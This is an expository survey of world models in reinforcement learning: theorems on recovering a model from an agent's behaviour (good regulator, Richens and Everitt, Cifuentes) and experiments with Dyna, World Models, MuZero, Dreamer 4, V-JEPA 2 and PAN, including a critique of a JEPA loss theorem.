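Only the error in the comparison between two policies affects which one is chosen, and it can be much smaller than the errors in their two values. The comparison model in *PrimeSim* underestimated the success rates of two policies by 12.0 and 12.7 percentage points. These errors nearly cancel, so the predicted difference between the policies is off by only 0.7 points. The errors don't cancel for the two best policies, where the model predicts a gain of 2.6 points from replacing the policy that succeeds 85 per cent of the time with one that succeeds 82 per cent of the time. That prediction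 is off by 5.6 points, and a designer who knew errors could be that large would have kept the better policy.

An agent that learns its model from data can usually get only an error margin that holds with high probability. After watching 100 independent crossings, it can be 95 per cent sure that the observed success rate is within 0.14 of the true one. The margin also has to hold for every plan the agent considers, because the agent picks the one that looks best. If a margin fails 5 per cent of the time for a single plan, it can fail 40 per cent of the time for at least one of ten plans whose estimates are independent. A new plan often leads to situations where the baseline policy has supplied little data, so the margin may have to be widest for the plans that differ most from what the agent already does.

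Small mistakes add up if the agent decides whether to deviate at every step. Suppose each deviation lowers the return by 0.02 compared with following the baseline from that point on. At $\gamma = 0.99$, an agent that deviates at every step ends up with a return 2 lower than the baseline's. But if each deviation improves on the baseline, the combined policy is at least as good as the baseline from every state. The agent must also judge each deviation by what it will actually do next. The first half of a detour may be worthless if the agent replans halfway and turns back.

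The margin can also make a robot reject a plan that is better than the baseline. If a bridge holds with probability 0.69, a robot whose estimates can be off by 0.05 may estimate 0.64 and stay on the road. It then does no worse than the baseline but gets 0.81 less than it could have. The guarantee also doesn't account for the time that planning takes, which can cancel the benefit of a better prediction.

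## Theorems that recover a world model from an agent's behaviour

Adding a world model to a policy that already works is worthwhile only if the policy lacks the information the model would supply, and a good policy may not need that information. *Intelligence Without Representation* (Brooks, 1991) describes mobile robots that ran unsupervised in ordinary offices without a central model of the office. Each robot was a set of activities running in parallel, each connected directly to perception and action. Brooks argued that the world is its own best model. A robot that can look at a chair whenever it needs to doesn't have to remember where the chair is.

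Several theorems show that if an agent performs well by some standard, its behaviour must reflect how its environment works. The theorems differ greatly in their standards of performance and in their definitions of a model.

### The good regulator theorem

Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, studied regulators, which are devices that keep some outcome steady. For a heating controller, the system is the weather, the regulator's response is the heat it supplies, and the two together determine the indoor temperature $Z$. Conant and Ashby call a regulator optimal if it makes the entropy of the outcome as low as possible:

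$$H(Z) = -\sum_z p(z) \log p(z).$$

Entropy measures how unpredictable the outcome is, and it is zero if the outcome is always the same. It does not depend on which outcome that is, so a controller that holds a room at 40 degrees scores the same as one that holds it at 20.

The theorem is that the simplest optimal regulator chooses its response as a function of the system's state. To prove it, suppose an optimal controller sometimes responds to frost with high heat and sometimes with low heat, and the two lead to different temperatures. One temperature is at least as common as the other over the whole year. If the controller more often chose the response that leads to that temperature, the distribution of temperatures would become more uneven and its entropy would fall, so the controller wasn't optimal. All the responses an optimal controller gives to frost must therefore lead to the same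 temperature. It can use just one of them and do equally well, which makes its heat setting a function of the weather. Conant and Ashby call this function a model of the system, and infer that a brain that regulates well must form models of its environment.

A function can be a very poor model. In a cellar where the temperature never changes, the best controller leaves the heating off whatever the weather. That policy is a constant function of the weather, so under the good regulator theorem the controller counts as a model of the weather. *General agents contain world models* raises this objection, and Wentworth's *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021) makes a similar one about a regulator that copies the system's state to its output. Wentworth adds that the proof gives the regulator perfect information about that state, so it has nothing to reconstruct. According to *What Does it Mean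 for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025), real settings are very unlikely to satisfy the theorem's premises.

The title also overstates the result, since Conant and Ashby allow that some optimal regulators are not models, though these are needlessly complex. *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (2025) proves a version that covers every good regulator. In that version the model may be trivial, and it is an interpretation an observer can choose to adopt, not a property of the regulator alone.

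Wentworth repairs the theorem by requiring the regulator to store information before it learns which decision it will face. Suppose a robot inspects a bridge in the morning and learns in the afternoon what reward lies beyond it. The reward determines how safe the bridge must be to be worth crossing, so if any reward is possible, the robot has to remember the probability that the bridge will hold. Wentworth proves that an optimal regulator that stores as little as possible must store exactly the Bayesian posterior over the system's state, in some encoding. This holds if, for any two different posteriors, some later information would call for different decisions.

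That is a model in the ordinary sense, but it describes the state of the world and need not describe the effects of actions. The proof also depends on memory being limited. A robot with plenty of memory could store the raw sensor readings and calculate the probability later.

### Adapting to a changed environment

In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) prove that any agent with limited regret across a large enough set of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of the process that generates its data. If the agent is optimal after every change, the model is exact.

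A causal model contains more than correlations. Suppose a flag flies at a bridge exactly when the bridge is sound. Either a keeper inspects the bridge and then raises the flag, or raising the flag pulls a cable that locks the bridge in place. Both arrangements produce the same records, and "cross when the flag is up" is the right policy in both. Now suppose a passer-by raises the flag. The bridge is safe if there is a cable, but if there is only a keeper, the flag no longer shows whether the bridge is sound. If a robot responds correctly to this change and to many others, we can infer from its behaviour which arrangement it is in. Richens and Everitt use this idea to learn a causal model from the policies an agent follows under different changes.

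The requirement is demanding. A robot that has only seen the flag raised in the usual way can act optimally without knowing why the flag goes up, and the theorem does not apply to it.

### Agents that can reach many goals

*General agents contain world models*, by Richens, Everitt and two colleagues at Google DeepMind, keeps the environment fixed and varies the goal. The environment is an MDP without rewards. It has finitely many states, at least two actions and constant transition probabilities, and the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent sees the state, and its policy is a deterministic function of the history and the goal.

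The simplest goal is to bring about one of a given set of states and actions now, at the next step or eventually. A sequential goal is a list of simple goals to achieve in order, and its depth is the length of the list. A composite goal lets the agent choose between several sequences, and its depth is that of the longest one. In the paper's example, a maintenance robot can either fix a machine by a series of steps or go and alert an engineer.

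An agent has failure rate $\delta$ up to depth $n$ if, for every goal $\psi$ of depth at most $n$ and every possible starting state,

$$P(\pi \text{ achieves } \psi) \;\ge\; (1-\delta)\, \max_{\pi'} P(\pi' \text{ achieves } \psi).$$

If the best possible policy would achieve a goal 50 per cent of the time, an agent with $\delta = 0.2$ must achieve it at least 40 per cent of the time. The definition doesn't restrict how the agent works or how it was trained.

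Such an agent's policy is enough to estimate every transition probability. Suppose we want to know the probability $P$ that a bridge holds, and someone lifts the robot out of the ditch after each fall. We give the robot a goal it can achieve in either of two ways:

- honk first, then attempt the crossing five times and succeed at most $k$ times;
- flash its lights first, then attempt the crossing five times and succeed more than $k$ times.

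The first action commits the robot to one of the two, so choosing it is a bet on the number of successes. If $P = 0.8$, the bets have the following chances of winning.

| $k$ | At most $k$ successes | More than $k$ successes | Best first action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0003 | 0.9997 | Flash |
| 1 | 0.007 | 0.993 | Flash |
| 2 | 0.058 | 0.942 | Flash |
| 3 | 0.263 | 0.737 | Flash |
| 4 | 0.672 | 0.328 | Honk |

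An optimal robot switches from flashing to honking at $k = 4$, the median number of successes, so we estimate $P$ as 4/5. Any $P$ between about 0.69 and 0.87 would lead to the same switch, so a finer estimate requires more attempts. We need to see only the robot's first action to make this estimate, without watching it cross the bridge.

An agent with a positive failure rate may switch too early or too late, but only where the two chances are fairly close. Let $X$ be the number of successes in $m$ attempts and $k^*$ the point where the agent switches. The definition of $\delta$ implies that

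$$P(X \ge k^*) \ge \frac{1-\delta}{2-\delta} \quad \text{and} \quad P(X \le k^*) \ge \frac{1-\delta}{2-\delta}.$$

If $k^*$ were too far from the mean $mP$, too little probability would lie beyond it. Chebyshev's one-sided inequality puts the limit at $1/\sqrt{1-\delta}$ standard deviations, and the standard deviation of $X$ is $\sqrt{mP(1-P)}$. Each attempt uses up two subgoals, one for trying the action and one for its result, and the opening signal uses one more, so $n = 2m + 1$. Dividing by $m$ gives the bound on the error of the estimate $\hat P = k^*/m$:

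$$|\hat P - P| \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

For $P = 0.5$, $\delta = 0$ and $n = 51$, which allows 25 attempts, the error is at most 0.1. An agent that achieves goals only a tenth as often as the best policy would need $n = 501$ for the same accuracy. According to the paper, even an agent with a high failure rate must have learned accurate dynamics if it maintains that rate on deep enough goals.

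The bound is loose for optimal agents. The median number of successes is always within 1 of the mean, so with 25 attempts an optimal agent's switching point gives $P$ to within 0.04.

Rare events are harder to recover. At $P = 0.01$ and $n = 51$, the bound is about 0.02, twice the probability. The chance of no successes in 25 attempts is 78 per cent, so an optimal agent bets on "at most 0" and the estimate is zero. The estimate would be zero for any $P$ below 2.7 per cent. An agent can therefore meet the standard at this depth without distinguishing a 1 per cent risk from no risk.

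### What the goals assume

The theorem depends heavily on its unusual goals. They have no deadline, so the robot can always make another independent attempt, however long it takes to get back to the bridge. The proof needs every state to be reachable from every other, because a ditch with no way out would end the series of attempts and the calculation would no longer hold.

The robot must also choose its first action before it has tried the bridge. If it could decide whether to honk or flash after a hundred practice crossings, it could choose well with no prior knowledge of $P$. That would be in the spirit of Brooks, since the robot would be using the bridge itself as its model. The paper describes the relevant ability as succeeding without repeated attempts, perhaps because a failed attempt could be fatal.

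Harwood and colleagues find this class of goals unnatural and regard succeeding at it as equivalent to modelling the individual transition probabilities. This fairly describes the bets above, each of which tests knowledge of $P$ through a task. The theorem still has content, because an agent that can carry out any instruction of this kind can carry out these bets, and the proof needs only a small set of them for each transition. But the theorem is weak evidence about an agent that handles a wide range of everyday tasks and could not follow an instruction to fail at least 11 times out of 25.

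*General agents contain world models* concludes that no agent can learn to handle a wide range of long tasks without learning a world model. This is right for agents that meet the definition, in the sense that their policies contain enough information to work out the dynamics. Learning such a policy is therefore at least as hard as learning the dynamics. The conclusion is compatible with model-free training, including Q-learning, as long as the resulting policy handles all the goals.

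Handling new goals takes less knowledge than handling new environments. A robot that knows the transition probabilities can plan for any goal in a fixed environment, but these probabilities generally don't determine the causal relation between two things that change at the same moment, such as the flag and the bridge. So a robot can be optimal for every composite goal without knowing whether there is a keeper or a cable, but the 2024 theorem implies that an agent must know this if it adapts to enough changes in its environment.

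If an agent is competent only according to the world model it believes in, the same queries recover that model instead of the true dynamics. A robot that wrongly believes the bridge holds 80 per cent of the time will switch at 4 out of 5, whatever the true probability. These queries derive a world model from a policy and its goals, whereas planning derives a policy from a world model and a goal, and inverse reinforcement learning derives a goal from a policy and a world model.

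### One-step goals and a test in a small environment

The bound is uninformative at depth 1 because its denominator is zero. A second theorem in the paper shows that a better proof would not fix this, because an agent can be optimal for every goal it must achieve with its next step without revealing anything definite about any single transition probability.

This is because such an agent only compares actions. If the robot wants to be at the charger at the next step and turns left, left is at least as likely to get it there as right, but the chances could be 90 and 80 per cent, or 2 and 1 per cent, or equal. In an environment where all actions have the same effects, every policy is optimal for every one-step goal, so any policy is consistent with any value of a given transition probability. When a goal involves a sequence of events, the agent has to weigh several successes against several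 failures, and that comparison depends on the size of the transition probability.

The paper tests the recovery method on a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, in which most transitions are impossible. The agent learned from a record of random behaviour and could handle deeper goals when the record was longer. The experimenters trained it on ten different records of each length. At every length, the agent failed completely at some goals, so its worst-case failure rate was 1 and the theorem gave no guarantee.

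A simplified version of the method nevertheless recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error. This error shrank roughly as $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ was the greatest depth at which the agent's average failure rate was at most 4 per cent. So the method can work for agents that do well on average but sometimes fail badly, as real agents tend to do. Even when the average error is low, the error can still be large for the one transition that a plan depends on.

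The paper suggests using such methods for safety. If a model-free agent becomes more capable than any model its designers can build, the designers could extract a model from the agent and use it to check the agent's plans. The method would have to improve a great deal first. With 25 attempts, it needs 25 queries for each of the 1,900 transitions in an environment with 20 states and 5 actions, or 47,500 in all. A warehouse described by 30 yes-or-no facts has more than a billion billion possible transitions for each action.

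### Random policies, hidden states and simpler goals

The 2025 theorem assumes that the agent sees the state and never randomises. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions.

Random policies weaken the result because an agent can hedge. Suppose the robot tosses a coin to decide whether to honk or flash, then does its best to win the bet. The chances of the two bets add up to 1, so the robot wins half the time whatever $P$ is. The best policy wins at most all the time, so the robot's failure rate on these goals is never above one half, and its first actions reveal nothing. Cifuentes therefore requires $\delta < 1/2$. A capable agent must then favour the better bet whenever the gap between the two is large enough, and we look for the point where the more probable first action changes. With $m$ attempts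 and $L = \ln\frac{2(1-\delta)}{1-2\delta}$, the error is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)L}{m}} + \frac{2L}{3m} + \frac{1}{m}.$$

With 25 attempts and $P = 0.5$, this bound is 0.18 for an optimal agent and 0.28 at $\delta = 0.4$. For an agent that doesn't randomise, the bounds are 0.1 and 0.13.

The same bound holds if the agent sees only observations, even if every state produces the same observation. A robot in total darkness can't tell whether it is at the bridge, but it can still achieve the goal by moving at random after its opening signal. It will eventually attempt the crossing often enough, and each attempt succeeds with probability $P$. The robot needs skill only to choose the signal, which requires knowing $P$.

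This extension depends on stating the goals in terms of the true states, so the robot can achieve a goal without ever knowing that it has done so. Cifuentes points out that if the goals referred only to observations, a robot in the dark could be optimal without knowing the dynamics. A penalty for slowness might also make the theorem false, since random wandering would no longer be the best way to reach the bridge. The result therefore has limited relevance to partially observed tasks where speed matters or the agent must be able to tell when it has finished.

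Cifuentes also simplifies the goals. Each either-or goal with 25 attempts, written out in full, is a list of $2^{25}$ sequences (about 34 million), one for each order of successes and failures. The new proof uses goals with only two sequences, such as "succeed $r$ times in a row" or "fail $q$ times in a row", and each sequence starts with its own signal. An optimal robot chooses the first if $P^r$ is larger than $(1-P)^q$.

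Suppose $P = 0.3$. Ten failures in a row have a probability of 0.028. The robot prefers two successes in a row, which have a probability of 0.09, to ten failures, but it prefers ten failures to three successes, which have a probability of only 0.027. These two choices alone show that $P$ lies between about 0.245 and 0.302. With this method the error shrinks as $\log n / n$, faster than the $1/\sqrt{n}$ of the original bound, and the number of goals needed for each transition grows only in proportion to $n$. The version for imperfect agents again requires $\delta < 1/2$, although Cifuentes thinks this condition is probably unnecessary here.

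### How much a single policy reveals

Most agents have one task, and for these Harwood and colleagues ask how much the optimal policy reveals about the environment. They measure the answer in bits, where one bit is the information that halves the range of possibilities. For $n$ states and $m$ actions, it is exactly

$$n \log_2 m \text{ bits.}$$

This follows from their result that each of the $m^n$ deterministic policies that depend only on the current state is uniquely optimal in an equal share of all possible environments. Learning which policy is optimal therefore narrows the range of environments to $1/m^n$ of its original volume.

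With 20 states and 5 actions, the policy carries about 46 bits. The environment has $20 \times 5 \times 19 = 1{,}900$ free transition probabilities, since the 20 probabilities for each state and action must sum to 1. Recording only whether each is above or below some typical value could take 1,900 bits, so the policy for one task is a very incomplete record of the dynamics.

It also takes 46 bits to write this policy down, because it is a list of 20 choices among 5 actions. The policy can carry at most that much information on average, whatever the prior. Harwood and colleagues show that all 46 bits are information about the environment, provided that the prior treats the actions alike, as the uniform prior does. A designer who already knew that the first action was best everywhere would learn nothing from the optimal policy.

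The formula holds for discounted, averaged and finite sums of rewards, but only for a policy that is exactly optimal, has no memory and never randomises. Harwood and colleagues leave nearly optimal policies for later work.

The formula applies even to an agent that cares only about its next reward, provided that any state can be the starting one. This is consistent with the theorem about one-step goals, which concerns limits that hold with certainty. If the robot turns left to reach the charger, we can't put a firm limit on the chance that left gets it there. We can still conclude that a high chance is more likely than we thought before, because environments in which left is the better choice tend to be ones in which it works well. Harwood and colleagues measure this shift in probability.

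### An optimal agent without a model of its environment

*A Model-Free Universal AI*, by contrast, describes an agent, AIQI, that keeps a Bayesian mixture over predictors of its return instead of over environments. The return covers a fixed number of steps and is rounded to one of a fixed set of levels. AIQI never simulates what the environment will do. At each step it takes the action with the highest predicted return, except that with a small probability it acts at random.

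The main theorem establishes a slightly relaxed form of strong asymptotic optimality. For any tolerance $\varepsilon > 0$, AIQI can be set up so that, with probability 1 in every environment of the chosen class, its long-run value is at most $\varepsilon$ below the optimum. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, $\gamma = 0.9$ and values between 0 and 1, the conditions allow exploration on at most 0.1 per cent of steps, and require at least 1,000 levels of return and a horizon of 66 steps. A return is known only after those steps, so each predictor uses returns recorded at least 104 steps apart.

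The remaining condition is a grain of truth, which means the mixture must include the correct predictor of AIQI's own returns. Reflective oracles can supply a suitable class of predictors.

Yegon Kim and Juho Lee take this result to show that asymptotic optimality doesn't require an explicit world model. It doesn't conflict with *General agents contain world models*. AIQI maximises one reward, and its guarantee covers only the histories it produces in the long run. That paper's 2025 theorem concerns an agent that can succeed at any of a large set of goals without practice. An agent that met that standard by predicting returns would reveal the transition probabilities just as a planner would.

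AIQI is called "model-free" because of the quantity it predicts, but its definition allows a predictor to calculate returns by simulating the environment. If the mixture gives a high weight to such a predictor, AIQI is effectively simulating its environment.

Kim and Lee also prove that AIQI can fail if it has to learn from the behaviour of a policy it doesn't control. In the earlier example of the shortcut with two lanes, a safe option gives 0.6 and driving into the open lane gives 1. If AIQI learns by watching a driver who often takes the shortcut and picks a lane at random, the shortcut returns 0.5 on average, so AIQI predicts 0.5 and chooses the safe option. An agent that learned a world model from the same driver would work out that it could look first and take the open lane, because the model doesn't depend on who was driving. Hutter's self-optimising result gives AIXI this ability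 whenever some policy can achieve it.

### Recoverable, represented and used

A world model can be recovered from an agent's choices even if it isn't a separate part of the agent. A robot could consult a vast table that lists the best first action for every either-or goal. It would behave exactly like an optimal planner, so the queries would recover $P$, even though no entry in the table holds the value 0.8 and no part of the robot simulates a crossing. The theorem implies only that whoever filled in the table knew $P$ well enough to place the switches correctly.

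An agent may also have an accurate model that its choices don't reveal. *General agents contain world models* describes an agent that has learned the dynamics but makes planning mistakes. Its failure rate is too high for the theorem, and the queries may miss knowledge that could be found by examining its internal workings.

| Robot | Recoverable from its choices | Represented inside it | Used to plan |
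|---|---|---|---|
| Looks up the best first action in a complete table | Yes | No | No |
| Predicts the results of its actions but acts from habit | Not in general | Yes | No |
| Simulates both options but often compares them wrongly | Not reliably | Yes | Yes |
| Simulates both options and compares them correctly | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The 2025 theorem distinguishes agents only by the first column, and the paper states that it does not show whether an agent uses its model to plan. Brooks's position concerned the other two columns, since the dispute was over central representations and planning. The theorem would count against Brooks only if robots built his way could also handle every goal in the required set. It would then show that their many separate activities jointly encode the dynamics.

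If a model can be recovered from a neural network's policy, the network's activations must encode that model in some form, because the policy is computed from them. The model could be spread across the activations as thinly as $P$ is across the table. To find out whether the network represents $P$ in one place and plans with it, researchers have to find what seems to be the stored estimate in the activations, change it and see whether the robot changes its route.

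## Experiments in games and robotics with learned models

To test whether building a model is a good way to become competent, researchers let an agent learn or plan in a model and then score the agent in the environment itself. The theorems about recovering a model from an agent's behaviour don't settle this question.

### Dyna and a controller trained in a dream

Richard Sutton's Dyna architecture, published in 1991, uses a model for extra practice. After each real step, a Dyna agent updates its table of values as in Q-learning and records in its model what the action led to. It then picks some states and actions it has tried before, looks up the model's prediction for each, and applies the same update to these simulated steps. In a small maze from Sutton and Barto's textbook, an agent that learned only from real steps needed about 25 episodes to find a near-optimal path, while an agent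 that added 50 simulated steps to each real one needed about three.

The maze was deterministic, so the model correctly predicted the result of every move the agent had tried. David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber used a much less reliable model in their 2018 paper *World Models*, which is credited with reviving the idea for neural networks. Their agent compressed each frame of a video game into a short code, predicted the next code with a recurrent network, and chose actions with a very small controller. In one test, based on the game Doom, the player dodges fireballs and scores a point for each time step survived. The controller trained entirely inside the model before Ha and Schmidhuber tried it in the actual game.

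A setting called temperature controlled how random the model's predictions were. At a low temperature, the controller survived 2,086 steps on average in the model but only 193 in the game, fewer than the 210 of a random policy. It had found ways of moving that stopped the simulated monsters from firing. A higher temperature made it harder to survive in the model but also harder to exploit the model's flaws. At that setting, the controller averaged 918 steps in the model and 1,092 in the game, well above the 750 that counted as solving the task.

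### Three kinds of prediction

Later systems differ most in what their models predict.

| System | What the model predicts | Training targets | How the agent chooses actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuZero | Reward, value and policy | Actual rewards, later results and the search's own choices | Tree search at every move |
| Dreamer 4 | Compact codes for the next video frames | Codes from an encoder trained to reconstruct frames | A policy trained inside the model |
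| V-JEPA 2 | Representations of the next video frames | Representations from an encoder that never reconstructs frames | Search over short action sequences at every step |

### MuZero

MuZero, which DeepMind published in *Nature* in 2020, has three networks, trained together. The first turns recent observations into a hidden state. The second takes a hidden state and an action and predicts the reward and the next hidden state. The third takes a hidden state and estimates its value and a probability for each action.

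To choose a move, MuZero builds a tree of possible futures. Each simulation starts from the current hidden state and follows actions that have a high estimated value, that the policy rates as likely or that the search has rarely tried. When it reaches a new hidden state, it adds that state to the tree and uses its predicted value to update the estimates along the path. MuZero runs 800 simulations per move in board games and 50 in Atari games, and is then most likely to play the action the search visited most.

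To train, MuZero takes a stretch of past play, encodes its first position, and runs the model forward five steps using the actions taken in that play. It adjusts all three networks so that the predicted rewards match the real ones, the predicted values match what happened later, and the predicted policy matches the search's visit counts. The hidden state doesn't have to resemble a board or a screen, which fits the principle of value equivalence.

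In chess, shogi and Go, MuZero matched or slightly exceeded AlphaZero, an earlier DeepMind program that searches with the true rules. MuZero could check which moves were legal in the actual position, but during the search it used only its learned model. These results are strong evidence that a learned model can replace a known one, at least in deterministic games with unlimited practice.

MuZero's median score across 57 Atari games was about 20 times that of a human tester, with both scores measured from the level of random play. Training took 20 billion frames per game, or more than ten years of continuous play. The model-free agent R2D2 had reached about 19 times the human level, so MuZero's advantage on this measure was modest, though R2D2 used nearly twice as many frames. A variant of MuZero that reused old data more heavily reached about seven times the human level with 200 million frames,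 or 39 days of play.

### Dreamer 4

The Dreamer agents learn a policy from simulated experience, as Dyna does, but their models work with compressed video. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) introduced Dreamer 4, which is trained in four steps and learns to play the video game Minecraft from recordings alone.

1. An encoder and a decoder learn to compress video frames and reconstruct them. Training hides a random share of each image, up to 90 per cent, so the encoder must use the surrounding context.
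2. With the encoder frozen, the world model learns to predict the codes of later frames from earlier codes and actions. It starts from random noise and removes the noise in four passes per frame. Most of the video can lack any record of the player's actions.
3. The model gains outputs for actions and rewards. It learns to imitate the recorded players and to predict reward on a range of tasks.
4. The policy practises inside the model. Starting from a recorded moment, it chooses actions, the model simulates the results, and a further output estimates the value beyond the simulated stretch. Training makes an action more likely if it turned out better than expected and less likely if it turned out worse.

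In the last step, a penalty keeps the policy close to a frozen copy of the imitation policy. The penalty also limits the exploitation of model errors that Ha and Schmidhuber observed, because it keeps the policy near the training data. In the game, the policy acts without search.

Dreamer 4 trained without interacting with the game it was tested on, Minecraft. The test task was to obtain a diamond, which takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions. Hafner and colleagues report that Dreamer 4 is the first agent to obtain diamonds this way, and that it clearly outperformed OpenAI's earlier offline agent, VPT, with a hundredth of the data. DAIR.AI's summary of the work, *training agents inside of scalable world models*, gives the training data as about 2,500 hours of play and the success rate for making an iron pickaxe, a step towards the diamond, as 29 per cent. Dreamer 4 obtained a diamond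 in fewer than 1 per cent of episodes.

The discount factor during training is 0.997, so a reward 20,000 steps away is multiplied by less than $10^{-26}$. The policy can't learn to chop wood from the reward for a diamond that far off, so it depends on rewards for intermediate tasks, which people defined in advance.

The same summary describes a test in which people tried 16 Minecraft tasks inside the model, such as placing blocks and riding boats. They succeeded at 14, while two earlier Minecraft models failed at many tasks involving objects. The model takes in 9.6 seconds of past video, so it has no record of a chest that has been out of view for longer.

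### V-JEPA 2

Meta's V-JEPA 2 (2025) is a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). In its first stage of training, it receives video clips with large parts hidden. An encoder represents the visible parts, and a predictor uses that representation to predict the representations of the hidden parts. The targets come from a second encoder, whose weights slowly follow those of the first. No decoder turns the representations back into images. *Reinforcement Learning* explains that hiding parts of the input makes the task harder because the input then shares less information with the target. It also notes that a small colour image contains 150,528 numbers, while its representation often has about 1,000.

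Meta's team trained this encoder on more than a million hours of internet video, then froze it. They then trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of recordings of a robot arm and its movements. The predictor uses the current representation and a proposed movement to predict the next representation.

The planner receives a picture of the goal. It samples several hundred short action sequences, predicts the representation each would lead to, and measures how far that is from the representation of the goal picture. It then samples new sequences close to the best ones and repeats this several times. As usual in model predictive control, the arm carries out only the first action before the planner starts again.

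Meta's team tested the system on robot arms in two laboratories that had supplied none of the training data. Given pictures of the intermediate stages as subgoals, it picked up a cup and put it in the right place in 80 per cent of trials. Octo, a policy trained by imitation, succeeded in 15 per cent. With a box, the system succeeded in 65 per cent of trials and Octo in 10 per cent. Each laboratory ran only ten trials per task.

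Planning at every step is slow. V-JEPA 2, for example, took about 16 seconds to choose an action. Xing and colleagues, who argue that such planners rarely look more than 10 to 20 steps ahead, prefer to train a policy inside the model, so that most of the computation happens before the agent acts. But a trained policy keeps the errors it learned from the model until it is retrained, while a planner can use an improved model immediately.

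### The case against predicting every detail

Yann LeCun proposed the JEPA approach in 2022, when he was Meta's chief AI scientist. He argued that the future contains far more detail than an agent can predict or use. For example, a robot approaching a bridge can't predict the exact pattern of ripples on the water two seconds later. A model trained to output every pixel still uses capacity on the ripples, while a JEPA can leave them out of its representation and predict the rest.

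Xing and colleagues object that a system trained this way can leave out everything. With $h$ for the encoder, $f$ for the world model, $o$ for the present observation and $o'$ for the next one, the basic JEPA loss is the average of

$$L_{\text{latent}} = \lVert f(h(o), a) - h(o') \rVert.$$

If the encoder gives the same output for every picture, the model can predict that output perfectly and the loss is zero. This is called collapse. Their alternative adds a decoder $g$ and compares the result with the actual observation:

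$$L_{\text{gen}} = \lVert g(f(h(o), a)) - o' \rVert.$$

With a collapsed encoder, the model now predicts the same picture every time, so it does badly whenever the next picture varies predictably. The formal statement omits the condition that the variation be predictable, and requires only that the data contain two different next observations. But if a coin toss decides between two pictures, and neither the present picture nor the action helps predict the toss, a constant prediction can be as good as any other.

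Xing and colleagues' objection to latent prediction is correct for the basic loss, but working JEPA systems add safeguards. *CF-JEPA* (2026) lists several, including an encoder trained beforehand on another task and extra loss terms that penalise representations for varying too little. Xing and colleagues reply that such terms are hard to tune and understand. This is a fair practical complaint, but it is weaker than the claim that latent prediction fails.

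They also note that a JEPA takes its own predictions as input, so its errors compound like those of any step-by-step model. They describe its predictions as deterministic, which would be a serious limitation when, for example, a bridge may hold or break. Many current systems are deterministic, but *Reinforcement Learning* gives a general form of JEPA in which the predictor also takes a random input, so it can produce both outcomes.

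### A theorem about the two losses

Xing and colleagues also prove a theorem that is meant to show why latent prediction is the weaker standard. Suppose that decoding any representation and encoding the result gives back nearly the same representation, with an error of at most $\varepsilon$. Their theorem states that

$$L_{\text{latent}} \le L_{\text{gen}} + \varepsilon.$$

This is false as stated. Suppose an observation is a single number, the encoder multiplies it by 10, and the decoder divides by 10. Decoding a representation and encoding the result recovers it exactly, so $\varepsilon = 0$. If the next observation is 1, its representation is 10. A model that predicts 11 has a latent loss of 1, but the decoded prediction is 1.1, so the generative loss is only 0.1.

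The error is in a step that treats each prediction as a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The proof relies on the data-processing inequality, by which no transformation can make two probability distributions easier to tell apart. That is true, but multiplying by 10 also makes the curves ten times wider, and the proof keeps their width at 1. The theorem can be repaired by including the most that the encoder can stretch any distance, $K$:

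$$L_{\text{latent}} \le K L_{\text{gen}} + \varepsilon.$$

In the example $K = 10$, and the two sides are equal.

The repaired version supports part of the original argument. If $K$ is moderate, a model that predicts observations accurately also predicts representations accurately, but a model that predicts representations accurately may not predict observations accurately. Suppose each observation consists of the distance to a bridge and the width of a crack in it. An encoder that keeps only the distance can have a latent loss of zero, but no decoder could recover the crack's width, so a robot using that model could drive onto a bridge that is about to break.

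But if the second number describes ripples on the water, the same encoder does exactly what LeCun wants. Only the crack should change the robot's choice, but the theorem doesn't distinguish between the two cases, so it can't settle the dispute.

A loss on observations also gives very little weight to some important details. In an image of 150,528 numbers, a ball that fits in a square 10 pixels wide accounts for at most 300 of them, or 0.2 per cent. A model that leaves out the ball could have a lower loss than one that includes it but gets the lighting slightly wrong.

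*A Generalization Theory for JEPA-Based World Models* (2026) gives theoretical support for the view that good latent prediction can be enough for planning, provided that the loss excludes collapse to a constant encoder and the representation has enough dimensions to capture how the environment changes. It studies a version of the latent loss that also penalises a prediction for resembling unrelated observations, which generally makes this collapse a poor solution. It bounds a planner's shortfall by a quantity proportional to the number of steps and to the square root of the worst prediction loss for any action.

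### What the PAN experiments test

*PAN* (Liu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built on the principles that the same group set out in *Critiques of World Models*. It combines a vision encoder, a language model that predicts the next state from a text instruction, and a video decoder that turns the prediction into a short clip. In response to LeCun, Liu, Gu and colleagues argue that the decoder doesn't have to get every pixel right. The decoder also takes the previous clip as input, with noise added to hide incidental detail while keeping the layout of the scene.

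PAN's design is closer to a JEPA than one might expect from the dispute. Its loss compares compressed codes for short stretches of video, not raw pixels. The joint training stage updates only the video generator and a set of query inputs, while the encoder and the language model stay frozen. A frozen encoder can't collapse under either loss, so PAN's results don't test the claim that reconstruction prevents collapse. Dreamer 4 also combines the two approaches, since it trains its encoder by reconstruction and then predicts codes.

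*PAN* tests how consistent simulated scenes remain over nine successive instructions. On a scale of 0 to 100, PAN's consistency score fell from 87.0 to 69.9. Wan 2.1, the video generator from which the team built PAN's decoder, started higher, at 90.8, but fell to 29.1. Adding the noise method alone produced most of the improvement in a summary score for consistency, raising it from 36.2 to 60.9. The full system, which also includes the language model, reached 64.1. None of the versions replaced the loss on observations with a latent one, so the comparison gives little evidence about which loss is better.

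The team also paired PAN with a planning agent. The agent proposed actions, PAN simulated each one, and the agent chose the action whose predicted result looked closest to the goal. PAN raised the agent's success rate by 26.7 percentage points on open-ended household tasks and 23.4 on arranging blocks. *World Reasoning Arena* (2026), which describes the benchmark, reports 15 household scenarios and 47 block arrangements, so the gains amount to four and eleven extra successes. The four extra household successes could easily be partly luck. Some of the other world models made the agent worse at certain tasks, as one would expect when simulations look convincing but are wrong about what an action does.

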